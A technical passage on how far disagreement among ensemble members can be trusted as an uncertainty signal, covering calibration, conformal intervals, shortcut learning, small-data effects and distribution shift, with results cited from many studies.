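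Deep ensembles have a further problem, because their members all train on the same data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, separate the error that comes from the particular data set, which all members share, from the error that comes from each training run:

variance of the average = shared variance + (training-run variance / M)

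The spread among members estimates only the training-run variance, so it can be too small or too large as an estimate of the variance of their average. With five members and a training-run variance of 1, the spread is about 1 whatever the shared variance is, but the average has a variance of 4.2 if the shared variance is 4, and 0.2 if it is zero. One remedy is to repeat the last part of each network's training on simulated outcomes and use the resulting change in its predictions to estimate the shared variance.

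### Rescaling variances

A simpler correction multiplies every predicted variance by one constant, fitted to held-out cases:

k = average of (outcome − prediction)² / predicted variance

If errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, k is about 4 and every interval doubles in width. Like temperature scaling of a two-class average, this rescaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged. It can't correct an ensemble whose intervals are too narrow for some patients and too wide for others.

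Heiss and colleagues describe CLEAR, a method for numerical predictions that, like JUCAL, has two constants. One scales the width due to noise, and the other scales the width due to model uncertainty. CLEAR adds the two scaled widths to get the width of the interval. It did better than several recent methods across 17 data sets.

### Conformal intervals

Rescaling a variance gives correct intervals only if the errors have roughly the assumed distribution. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by taking the width directly from past errors. With 99 held-out patients and a target of 90%, one version works as follows:

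1. Divide each patient's absolute error by the ensemble's predicted standard deviation for that patient.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, q.
3. For a new patient, give the interval from prediction − q × standard deviation to prediction + q × standard deviation.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new patient and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's scaled error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds however poor the ensemble is, but it can fail when new patients differ from earlier ones.

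The 90% coverage is an average over patients. If 80% of patients are routine cases with 97.5% coverage and 20% are complicated cases with 60% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. The guarantee holds, but telling a patient with a complicated case that the interval is 90% reliable would mislead them.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 held-out patients, the coverage a particular hospital obtains varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Heiss and colleagues warn that an unlucky small calibration set can produce intervals that are much too narrow.

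Correct average coverage doesn't show that disagreement identifies the difficult cases. If an engineer replaced the ensemble's standard deviations with random positive numbers, the same procedure would still achieve 90% coverage on average, but some easy patients would get wide intervals and some hard patients narrow ones. To test whether disagreement is informative, the engineer has to measure coverage separately for patients with low and high disagreement, which requires enough labelled cases in each group.

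## Why agreement misleads after training on few examples

Ensemble members can all make the same error, so a decision can be wrong even when disagreement is low. A small training set can make shared errors more common, and it leaves few labelled cases for measuring how often unanimous decisions are wrong.

### Rules that the examples do not separate

Suppose that nurses X-ray the sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints a tag in the corner of the image. A classifier could detect a lung disease from the shadow it causes or from the tag. If the shadow is always right and the two cues agree on 95% of scans, the chance that 20 training scans contain no conflict between them is

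0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Reading the tag and reading the shadow then both fit the training data perfectly. If every member learns to read the tag because it is easier, the ensemble will be unanimous on every scan and wrong on 5% of them. If some members had learned to read the shadow instead, the ensemble would split on exactly those 5%, so disagreement would reliably flag them.

An engineer needs 59 training scans for a 95% chance of including at least one conflict. Even that may be too few, since a large network can memorise one exception and rely on the tag for every other scan.

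Neural networks often settle on the same easy cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image, but the networks used only the digit. Randomly swapping the digits between images reduced accuracy to chance, while swapping the photographs made no difference. Combining networks into ensembles did not solve the problem.

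These networks had 50,000 training images, so a large data set does not help if the cues never conflict in it. Conflicts did not always help either. In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial data sets, the simplest cue could give at most 95% accuracy and more complex cues could give 100%, yet the networks still relied on the simplest one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that if a straight boundary on one feature separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost exclusively on that feature, no matter how many others would work with a more complicated boundary.

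Members that share a shortcut can still disagree on inputs for which the shortcut gives no clear answer. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups, and coloured many of the training images according to their group. On unaltered images of the digit 0, which was not in the training set, the members often gave confident but conflicting answers. When the shortcut was a tiny coloured patch in every training image, members eventually began to agree again. The X-ray tag is a more dangerous shortcut because it gives a definite answer on every scan, even when that answer is wrong.

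### Penalties that make members alike

Engineers with few training examples often regularise their models, which means adding a penalty that keeps them simple. A common choice, weight decay, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. This stops a flexible model from fitting noise, but it can also remove disagreement between ensemble members on inputs that the training data don't cover.

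Recall the earlier linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose only training example has inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3. Its members disagreed about the input (1, 2) because w₂ kept its random starting value. With weight decay, training minimises

(3 − w₁)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The minimum is at w₁ = 3/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0. At λ = 0.1, every member predicts 2.73 for the new input, whatever its initial weights. If the true weights were 3 and 2, the right answer would be 7. The data contain no information about w₂ with or without the penalty, but the members disagree only when trained without it.

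In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh worked out how the penalty affects the error of large ensembles of linear models. Each member trains on a random part of the data. The table shows values calculated from their formulas for one of their settings, with as many examples as weights, a noise variance of 0.2 and unlimited members. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

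| Penalty λ | Examples each member leaves out | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

With the weak penalty, each member overfits, fitting noise in its training examples. Leaving out 27% of the examples makes each member less accurate but also makes the members' errors differ, so averaging removes more error than the smaller training sets add. The resulting error of 0.36 is the lowest that a linear model of this kind can reach with all the data. Sollich and Krogh therefore recommend that large ensembles use a smaller penalty than would be best for a single model. When the penalty exceeds the noise variance, as in the last row, leaving examples out only increases the error.

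Their aim was to reduce error, but the table also matters to anyone who treats disagreement as a sign of doubt. The last two ensembles are almost equally accurate, yet one has substantial ambiguity and the other has none. Changing the penalty could therefore make disagreement appear or disappear with little effect on error.

Leaving examples out helps less in small ensembles whose training is itself random. Sollich and Krogh found that it only did harm in ensembles of ten members when training was random enough. They expected most of their conclusions to hold roughly for non-linear models, but did not test any such models.

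### Members weakened by resampling

Bagging restores some disagreement, but it leaves each member with fewer distinct examples, which is a drawback when there are few to begin with. A bootstrap sample drawn from 50 scans contains about 32 distinct ones on average. A member that never saw a rare tumour in training may misread the next one and cause disagreement, even if any network trained on all 50 scans would recognise it. The disagreement then overstates the doubt that would remain after training on all the data.

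Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, tested a milder form of this problem with nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs in medical images. By default, nnU-Net uses five-fold cross-validation. It divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each on a different set of four parts, and tests each network on the remaining part. Researchers often reuse these networks as an ensemble. Of ten published studies that claimed to use deep ensembles, seven had used networks from cross-validation.

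Kirscher and colleagues compared these ensembles with deep ensembles of five networks, each trained on the full training set. Lower is better for both measures in the table. In this risk-coverage curve, "risk" means how poorly the outline overlaps with the experts' outline.

| Images | Cases | Calibration error, 80% of data each | Calibration error, all data | Risk-coverage area, 80% of data each | Risk-coverage area, all data |
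|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 19 | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| Abdominal CT | 89 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Retinal photographs | 749 | 0.199 | 0.179 | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The outlines were about equally accurate, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three data sets. Kirscher and colleagues also conclude that deep ensembles are better at detecting failures, but the evidence for this is weaker because the differences in the last two columns are small and not statistically significant. On the two larger data sets, the uncertainty of the cross-validation ensembles matched disagreement among human experts slightly better than that of the deep ensembles.

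The calibration result is consistent with weakened members making the ensemble underconfident, but does not prove it, because this measure of calibration error does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. A bootstrap sample also leaves out about 37% of the data, compared with 20% for cross-validation, and the study did not test the effect of this difference.

Resampling the training data may also add little useful variety to an ensemble of neural networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compares the variation caused by new training data with the variation caused by random choices in training. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, new data caused about a tenth as much variation as the random choices. With 5% of the set, or 2,500 images, it caused about a fifth as much. The ratio could be different with only 50 images.

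### Disagreement that shrinks when data are scarce

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes to test whether disagreement rises with fewer training examples, as it should if it measures missing knowledge. Jensen-Shannon disagreement rose as the training set shrank to 1,000 images, then fell as it shrank further.

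Ensemble members disagreed clearly more on wrong decisions than on right ones when the training set was large, but the distribution of disagreement was nearly the same for both when it was small. Low disagreement after training on few examples was therefore weak evidence that a decision was right.

Fellaji and Pennerath then varied both the amount of training data and the size of simpler networks. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was unexpectedly low for large networks trained on few images, even though these have the most freedom to fit the data in different ways. Larger networks were no less accurate than smaller ones, so a loss of accuracy does not explain the low disagreement. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, disagreement rose with less training data, as theory predicts, but still fell with larger networks.

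They did not identify the cause. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports a similar collapse in larger and more modern image networks, so the effect of model size is not limited to small experimental ones. The effect of scarce data is less general. *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* (2019), which predicts how long machines will last, found that epistemic uncertainty rose with less training data, though it used Bayesian networks rather than deep ensembles. An engineer therefore can't assume either pattern on a new task.

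### Too few labels to calibrate

Labelled cases could reveal these problems, but a small project has few to spare. Suppose an ensemble is unanimous on 20 held-out scans and right on all of them. The highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.14

If unanimous decisions were wrong 14% of the time, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Observing 20 correct unanimous decisions therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 14% on their error rate. One error among the 20 would raise that limit to 22%.

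In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) studied how to calibrate ensembles when few labels are available. They used between 500 and 5,000 labelled images per task and usually combined 30 networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained on 950 images and kept 50 to fit the calibration temperature.

Their training also used data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training examples. It included ordinary changes, such as rotating an image, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Mixup improves accuracy on small data sets, but training on mixed labels also makes networks less confident. On CIFAR-10, a single network had an ECE of 0.234 without augmentation, 0.207 with ordinary augmentation and 0.070 with mixup added.

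Averaging lowers confidence again, and after mixup it went too far. The table gives the results for networks trained with mixup.

| Data set | Labelled images | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, plain average | ECE, temperature fitted after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 89.3% | 90.5% | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 66.5% | 70.7% | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
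| Imagenette (photographs) | 1,000 | 78.7% | 80.9% | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 46.8% | 55.3% | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.021 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5,000 | 61.3% | 64.4% | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

Averaging improved accuracy but worsened calibration on every task, and adding members made calibration still worse. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.073 for one network to 0.124 for four and 0.139 for 15. Fitting a single temperature to the averaged predictions cut their ECE by more than half on four tasks and by 41% on the fifth. The best temperature was always below 1, so the averages were underconfident.

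Calibrating each network before averaging worked less well, because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident again. In one test, on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup, the individual networks were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.098, and averaging reduced the ECE to 0.059. Calibrating the networks before averaging gave an ECE of 0.132, while calibrating afterwards gave 0.034. A single calibrated network had an even lower ECE, 0.021, but it classified only 71% of images correctly, compared with 78% for the ensemble.

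The 50 calibration images were barely enough. When Rahaman and Thiery repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different sets of 50, the final ECE averaged 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.029, so an unlucky choice of images could lose much of the benefit. Corrections with many constants overfitted such small sets. Fitting the temperature to the training images, which would have saved labels, did not improve calibration, even with extra augmentation.

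Rahaman and Thiery also measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from its nearest training image. The ensembles' confidence fell with distance, but their accuracy fell faster, so they were more overconfident about distant images. A temperature below 1 raises confidence on all of these images, including those where it is already too high.

### Forcing members to differ on unlabelled data

Small projects often have many more unlabelled examples than labelled ones. *Something for (Almost) Nothing* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) uses the unlabelled ones to make ensemble members disagree. The method gives each member a different random label for every unlabelled image, so with ten members and ten possible labels, exactly one member gets the right label. Each member then trains on both the true labels and its own random ones, with a weight β that controls how much the random labels count.

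The invented labels differ between members, which stops the members from all making the same confident guess. Nine in ten of these labels are wrong, but their effects partly cancel when the members' predictions are averaged. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for ensembles of ten members, trained on 1,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled images.

| Network design | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, invented labels | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, invented labels |
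|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.184 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.155 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.238 | 0.098 | 0.253 | 0.040 |
| ResNet | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.197 | 0.135 |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case. The standard LeNet ensemble had a log loss of 9.4 on CIFAR-100. Giving all 100 answers equal probability would score 4.6, so the ensemble must have been severely overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery's mixup ensembles were underconfident. Having few training examples therefore does not determine whether an ensemble is overconfident or underconfident.

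Pitas and Arbel tried training sets of 1,000 to 40,000 images, and the improvement shrank as the sets grew. With 10,000 images, the ResNet ensemble still improved on CIFAR-100 but no longer on CIFAR-10. On large training sets, fitting random labels made calibration worse.

The experiments also used 5,000 labelled validation images, five times the smallest training set, to choose β and other settings. A real project with that many labels would train on most of them. The main comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the same improvement with those labels. The experiments did not measure whether the added disagreement ranked errors any better.

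### Recent tests on small chemical data sets

Drug research is a realistic test, because measuring a molecule's properties is expensive and data sets are often small. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks on 30 to 1,000 molecules. The errors were far larger than the spread among the members' predictions. In units of the members' standard deviation, the root-mean-square error ranged from 3.8 to 26.8 for networks that read the molecule's structure directly, and from 8.9 to 31.8 for simpler ones.

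If those scaled errors followed a normal distribution, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the prediction would contain the truth 40% of the time at 3.8 and 6% at 26.8. Such low coverage is partly expected, because the spread leaves out measurement noise and any error that the members share. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) found a similar problem with ensembles of five, whose intervals were meant to contain 90% of outcomes but contained between 34% and 84%, depending on the data set.

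Ensembles do much better after calibration. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) compared 11 methods on 22 data sets of 475 to 13,094 compounds, covering properties such as absorption and toxicity. They set aside about a fifth of each training set for calibration. For yes-or-no properties, they fitted one temperature after averaging, as Rahaman and Thiery recommend. For most ensembles that predicted numbers, they added a fitted amount of noise to the variance.

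An ensemble of ten networks, each also sampled with dropout, had the best average rank for accuracy, for the squared error of its probabilities and for the quality of its intervals, but it was not significantly better than the other four kinds of ensemble on any of these. LightGBM, which builds a sequence of decision trees, came first on more data sets for accuracy and squared error but did badly on other data sets. The main advantage of ensembles on small data sets is therefore consistency. The study did not retest the part of Rahaman and Thiery's advice about whether to calibrate before or after averaging.

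Fredsgaard and colleagues averaged 250 scores for each method on each data set, using ten ways of dividing the compounds, five folds and five random seeds. They found that testing on a single held-out fold with one seed would have given the same overall winner 37% of the time for accuracy, 20% for probabilities and 39% for intervals. A small project that compares several confidence scores on one test set may well choose the wrong one.

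### Checks for a user with little data

A direct test for shortcuts is to change one cue and leave the rest of the input alone. The hospital could edit the X-rays to swap tags between patients and count how many decisions change. If many do, the ensemble relies on the tag, however strongly its members agree. The test needs few or no labels, but it only finds shortcuts that someone thinks to check.

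Engineers can also retrain the ensemble with a weaker and a stronger penalty. If disagreement changes greatly while held-out error barely changes, the amount of disagreement mostly reflects the penalty, and a threshold chosen for one setting will not suit another. Another test is to retrain the ensemble on half of the examples. If disagreement falls, which is the pattern Fellaji and Pennerath found, it is a poor measure of missing knowledge on that task. A rise is reassuring but does not prove that disagreement identifies errors.

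The hospital can cross-validate the whole ensemble to measure errors without permanently giving up training data. With 100 labelled scans and five folds, it trains five complete ensembles, each on 80 scans, and gets a held-out decision on every scan. All members of an ensemble should train on the same 80 scans, which avoids the problem in Kirscher and colleagues' study, and all scans of one patient should stay in the same fold. The hospital can use the held-out decisions to fit one temperature and to compare disagreement with mean confidence. It can then train the final ensemble on all 100 scans, although the temperature may be slightly wrong for it because it was fitted to ensembles trained on less data.

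If the ensembles are unanimous on 60 of the 100 scans and right on all 60, the error rate of unanimous decisions could still be almost 5%. Repeating the procedure with different folds shows how much the results depend on the split, but it adds no patients, so ten repeats can't be counted as 600 unanimous decisions. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 unanimous decisions without an error.

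## Inputs unlike the training data

When a hospital replaces its scanner, its ensemble starts to receive images unlike those in the training set. Many engineers expect disagreement to rise, because the members must all fit the training examples but can make different predictions on inputs far from them. Disagreement would then warn of unfamiliar inputs, even ones that nobody thought to test for.

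### Why members can extrapolate alike

Members that are free to differ may still behave alike, because they usually share one design. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the function they compute is made of straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that these networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. If the true function keeps curving beyond the training data, every member will therefore fail to follow it.

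Suppose five networks learn y = x² from examples with x between 0 and 3. All five are right at x = 3, and the last straight pieces of their graphs have slopes of 5.0, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8.

| x | True value | Average prediction | Error | Standard deviation of members | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 6 |
| 6 | 36 | 25.2 | 10.8 | 0.85 | 13 |
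| 10 | 100 | 46.8 | 53.2 | 1.98 | 27 |

Disagreement does rise with distance, as the engineers expect, but the shared error rises much faster.

Classifiers have a further problem because their logits also grow linearly. If two members give disease logits of 5 and 20 on a distant input, softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.993 and almost exactly 1, which barely differ. The members disagree strongly only if their logits have opposite signs. Rocha and colleagues also tested ensembles on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. The exact rule, once recovered from the training data, determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries, but they found that deep ensembles gave wrong answers with high confidence on those queries.

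Training can also make members alike. For example, they may all learn the same shortcut from a small data set, or they may converge on one best prediction, as in the collapse theorem of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Only experiments can show how often members differ on unfamiliar inputs.

### Early tests with letters and corrupted images

In the paper that set out the deep ensemble method, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so a good classifier should spread its probability widely across the digits. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster as the researchers added networks than it did as they added samples from Monte Carlo dropout. For some letters, Monte Carlo dropout still assigned almost all the probability to one digit. The ensemble's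 members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

Adding networks doesn't change the expected entropy of an individual member, so the rise in total entropy must come from disagreement. This supports the expectation that members differ on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment does not show whether disagreement separates letters from digits better than the members' own uncertainty does.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used shifted images that still had a right answer, so they could measure calibration. They corrupted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

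| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest where calibration was hardest. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower expected calibration error than the ensemble (0.022 against 0.031), but a temperature fitted to clean images worked less well as the images became more corrupted. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

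The advantage did not extend to every task. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled the features in a data set of ad clicks, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than a single network's 0.097. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 classes absent from the training data. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their decisions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

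These results concern the averaged prediction. They show that averaging often helps under shift, but they don't isolate what disagreement contributes.

### Comparing images with equal member uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two contributions. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which gives

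uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of members + variance of members

Here the variance is summed over the possible answers. For Tuesday's scan, the split is 0.48 = 0.27 + 0.21.

Abe and colleagues tested whether ensemble members disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty, which would be expected if disagreement carries its own signal of unfamiliarity. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks. The shifted images showed the same classes but came from new collections or had been corrupted. Members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but at any given level of average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical on the two kinds of image. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

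An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the variance averages 0.20 on images with high average member uncertainty and 0.02 on the rest. If 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted ones have high uncertainty, the average variance is 0.038 on familiar images and 0.092 on shifted ones. Disagreement more than doubles only because more of the shifted images have high uncertainty. Once an image's average member uncertainty is known, the variance gives no further information about whether the image is shifted.

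This comparison rules out a substantial extra signal for the shifts that Abe and colleagues tested, though such a signal remains possible in principle. They also report that exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on unfamiliar data after a similar adjustment, and conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from a posterior.

Abe and colleagues next tested whether an ensemble and a larger network improve decisions on different images. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same squared error, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as one would expect between two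 equally good ensembles. The ensemble was therefore not helping with a particular group of images that the wider network missed.

Models that are more accurate on familiar images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so an ensemble's success under shift may only reflect its higher accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers compared ensembles with a large collection of single models. Both showed the same relationship between familiar and shifted error, with trend-line coefficients differing by at most 1%. An ensemble was therefore about as accurate on shifted images as a single model with the same accuracy on familiar ones.

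Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption. This seems to conflict with the findings of Abe and colleagues, but only Abe and colleagues chose single networks to match the ensemble's performance. Making a network larger is not enough by itself to improve its performance on shifted images, but a single network that matches an ensemble on familiar images is likely to match it on shifted ones too.

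The evidence on calibration is less direct. A single model's ECE on familiar images poorly predicted its ECE on shifted ones, so Abe and colleagues could not repeat this comparison with ECE. With a related measure based on squared calibration gaps, they found no advantage for ensembles. They still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve on a single network, since training one network to perform as well is not always easy.

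### Photographs from unknown classes

The shifted images in that study all belonged to classes the networks knew. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to distinguish images of those classes from nine sets of unfamiliar images, including textures, medical images and random noise. AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one.

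| Score | Average over nine sets | Similar ImageNet classes | Nature photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Average entropy of members | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |

The third score leaves out disagreement, yet it detected unfamiliar images as well as the total did. Disagreement alone detected them less well than a single network's entropy did. The ensemble's advantage over a single network therefore did not depend on using disagreement to detect unfamiliar images.

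Xia and Bouganis trace the poor result to the members' own uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction can't exceed ln 200, or 5.3, so

Jensen-Shannon disagreement ≤ 5.3 − average entropy of members

When ensemble members are each very unsure about an unfamiliar image, they can't disagree much. For example, if their average entropy is 4, disagreement can't exceed 1.3.

They propose that each network detects unfamiliar images and makes its own mistakes, which partly cancel when the scores are averaged. Variety among members still matters in this account, but as a way to reduce detection errors. The explanation also suggests averaging a better detection score, such as energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. Energy's average AUROC was 0.886 for one network and 0.902 when the scores of five networks were averaged. A single network using energy did slightly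 better than the whole ensemble using entropy.

Disagreement did best on one set, ImageNet-O, whose creators had selected unfamiliar images that a trained network classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that members were individually more confident on these images and so could disagree more. Disagreement may be most useful as a second detector for inputs like these, which a single network's confidence fails to flag. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* reports that Jensen-Shannon disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs best, which is another reason not to assume that the overall ranking in the table always holds.

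### World models and unfamiliar actions

A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action, so that a robot can compare plans before moving. Designers often use disagreement among ensemble members to decide which predictions to trust. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors of a simulated running robot. The predictors had different starting weights but shared one image-processing network with fixed weights.

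When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random actions, the correlation was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement gave almost no information about which predictions were worst. A further experiment varied the starting situation and the action separately, and the ranking worsened as either became less like the training data.

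In two other families of world models, disagreement still ranked errors across a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for the first family but reduced the other two correlations to 0.756 and 0.388. Vakalis therefore recommends retesting any such correction on each new family.

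Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in long predictions, because a world model feeds its own outputs back in as inputs. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found in *Biased Dreams* (2026) that the predicted sequence can drift towards situations that are well represented in the training data. The ensemble members agree in those situations, even as the sequence moves further from what would really happen.

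### Simulated airflow over new car shapes

Engineers also train networks to replace slow physical simulations. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compares an ensemble of five such networks with Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process bases part of its uncertainty on how far an input's learned features lie from stored reference points. All three methods learned to predict pressure and friction on the surface of fastback cars. The test cars also included notchbacks, which have a fairly similar shape, and estates, which have a much blunter rear.

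In the table, detection is the AUROC for telling a new body style from fastbacks. Error ranking is the rank correlation between uncertainty and error across points on the same car. The last column divides the growth in uncertainty about pressure by the growth in pressure error, so 1 means they grew in proportion.

| Method | Detection, notchbacks | Detection, estates | Error ranking, estates | Uncertainty growth / error growth, estates |
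|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, total uncertainty | 0.514 | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.841 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 0.565 | 0.869 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.562 | 0.883 | 0.564 | 0.823 |

The ensemble was clearly the best at detecting estates, but no method reliably detected notchbacks. Within each estate, the ensemble was no better than dropout at showing where the errors were, and the Gaussian process was considerably better. The ensemble's pressure error rose by 35% on estates while its spread rose by only 11%.

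Part of the Gaussian process's lead comes from a component trained to predict the size of the remaining errors. Without that component, its error-ranking score fell to 0.614, still above the ensemble's. When the task was to choose whole cars to send back to the slow simulator, the ensemble ordered estate cars best by pressure error, although the differences between methods were too small to be decisive.

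Before calibration, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 67% of the true values on estates. Using separate fastbacks to rescale its variances raised this to 94.7%, compared with 92.9% for dropout and 91.1% for the Gaussian process. These figures average over pressure and three components of friction, so they can be close to 95% even though the spread for pressure grew too little.

### Detecting a change and predicting an error

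How unfamiliar an input looks may not indicate how large an error it will cause. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, demonstrated this with three predictors of a simulated robot that pushes a block. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. A slippery floor multiplied the error in the block's predicted position by 2.79, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of ordinary runs, disagreement flagged only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

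The predictors received recent images showing how the block had responded to earlier pushes, but experiments on their inputs showed that they ignored this evidence that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would not help if every member ignored the same evidence. The gap between each prediction and the next real image did reveal the change, growing by a factor of 2.08, but this warning comes only after the robot has acted. The predictors had much less training than the original model they were based on, but the researchers confirmed that the original model ignored the same evidence.

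Disagreement can also become better at detecting a change in the inputs while becoming worse at locating errors. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes an ensemble of three networks that outline brain tumours. Severe blur raised disagreement by about 31%, while a single network's confidence barely changed. But as the corruption grew, disagreement became less reliable for identifying which parts of the outline were wrong.

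A test that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs can hide this difference. Suppose a hospital tests an ensemble on 1,000 scans from its old scanner, where it makes 50 errors, and 1,000 from its new one, where it makes 200. A score that is always 1 for the new scanner and 0 for the old can't distinguish right from wrong decisions on either machine, but its AUROC for detecting errors over all 2,000 scans is 0.67, because errors are more common on the new scanner.

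The hospital can check whether disagreement detects scans from the new scanner without labels, by comparing disagreement on the two sets of scans. To check whether disagreement identifies errors on the new scanner, the hospital needs to calculate the AUROC using only labelled scans from that machine.

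## Disagreement between language models

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can put the same question to another company's model. Separately developed models differ in design, training data and fine-tuning, whereas the networks in some ensembles differ only in their starting weights. However, developers train their models on much of the same public text, so every model can learn a misconception that is common in that text. The models are also not random draws from one training procedure, so the user can't use a vote among four of them to estimate how a fifth would answer.

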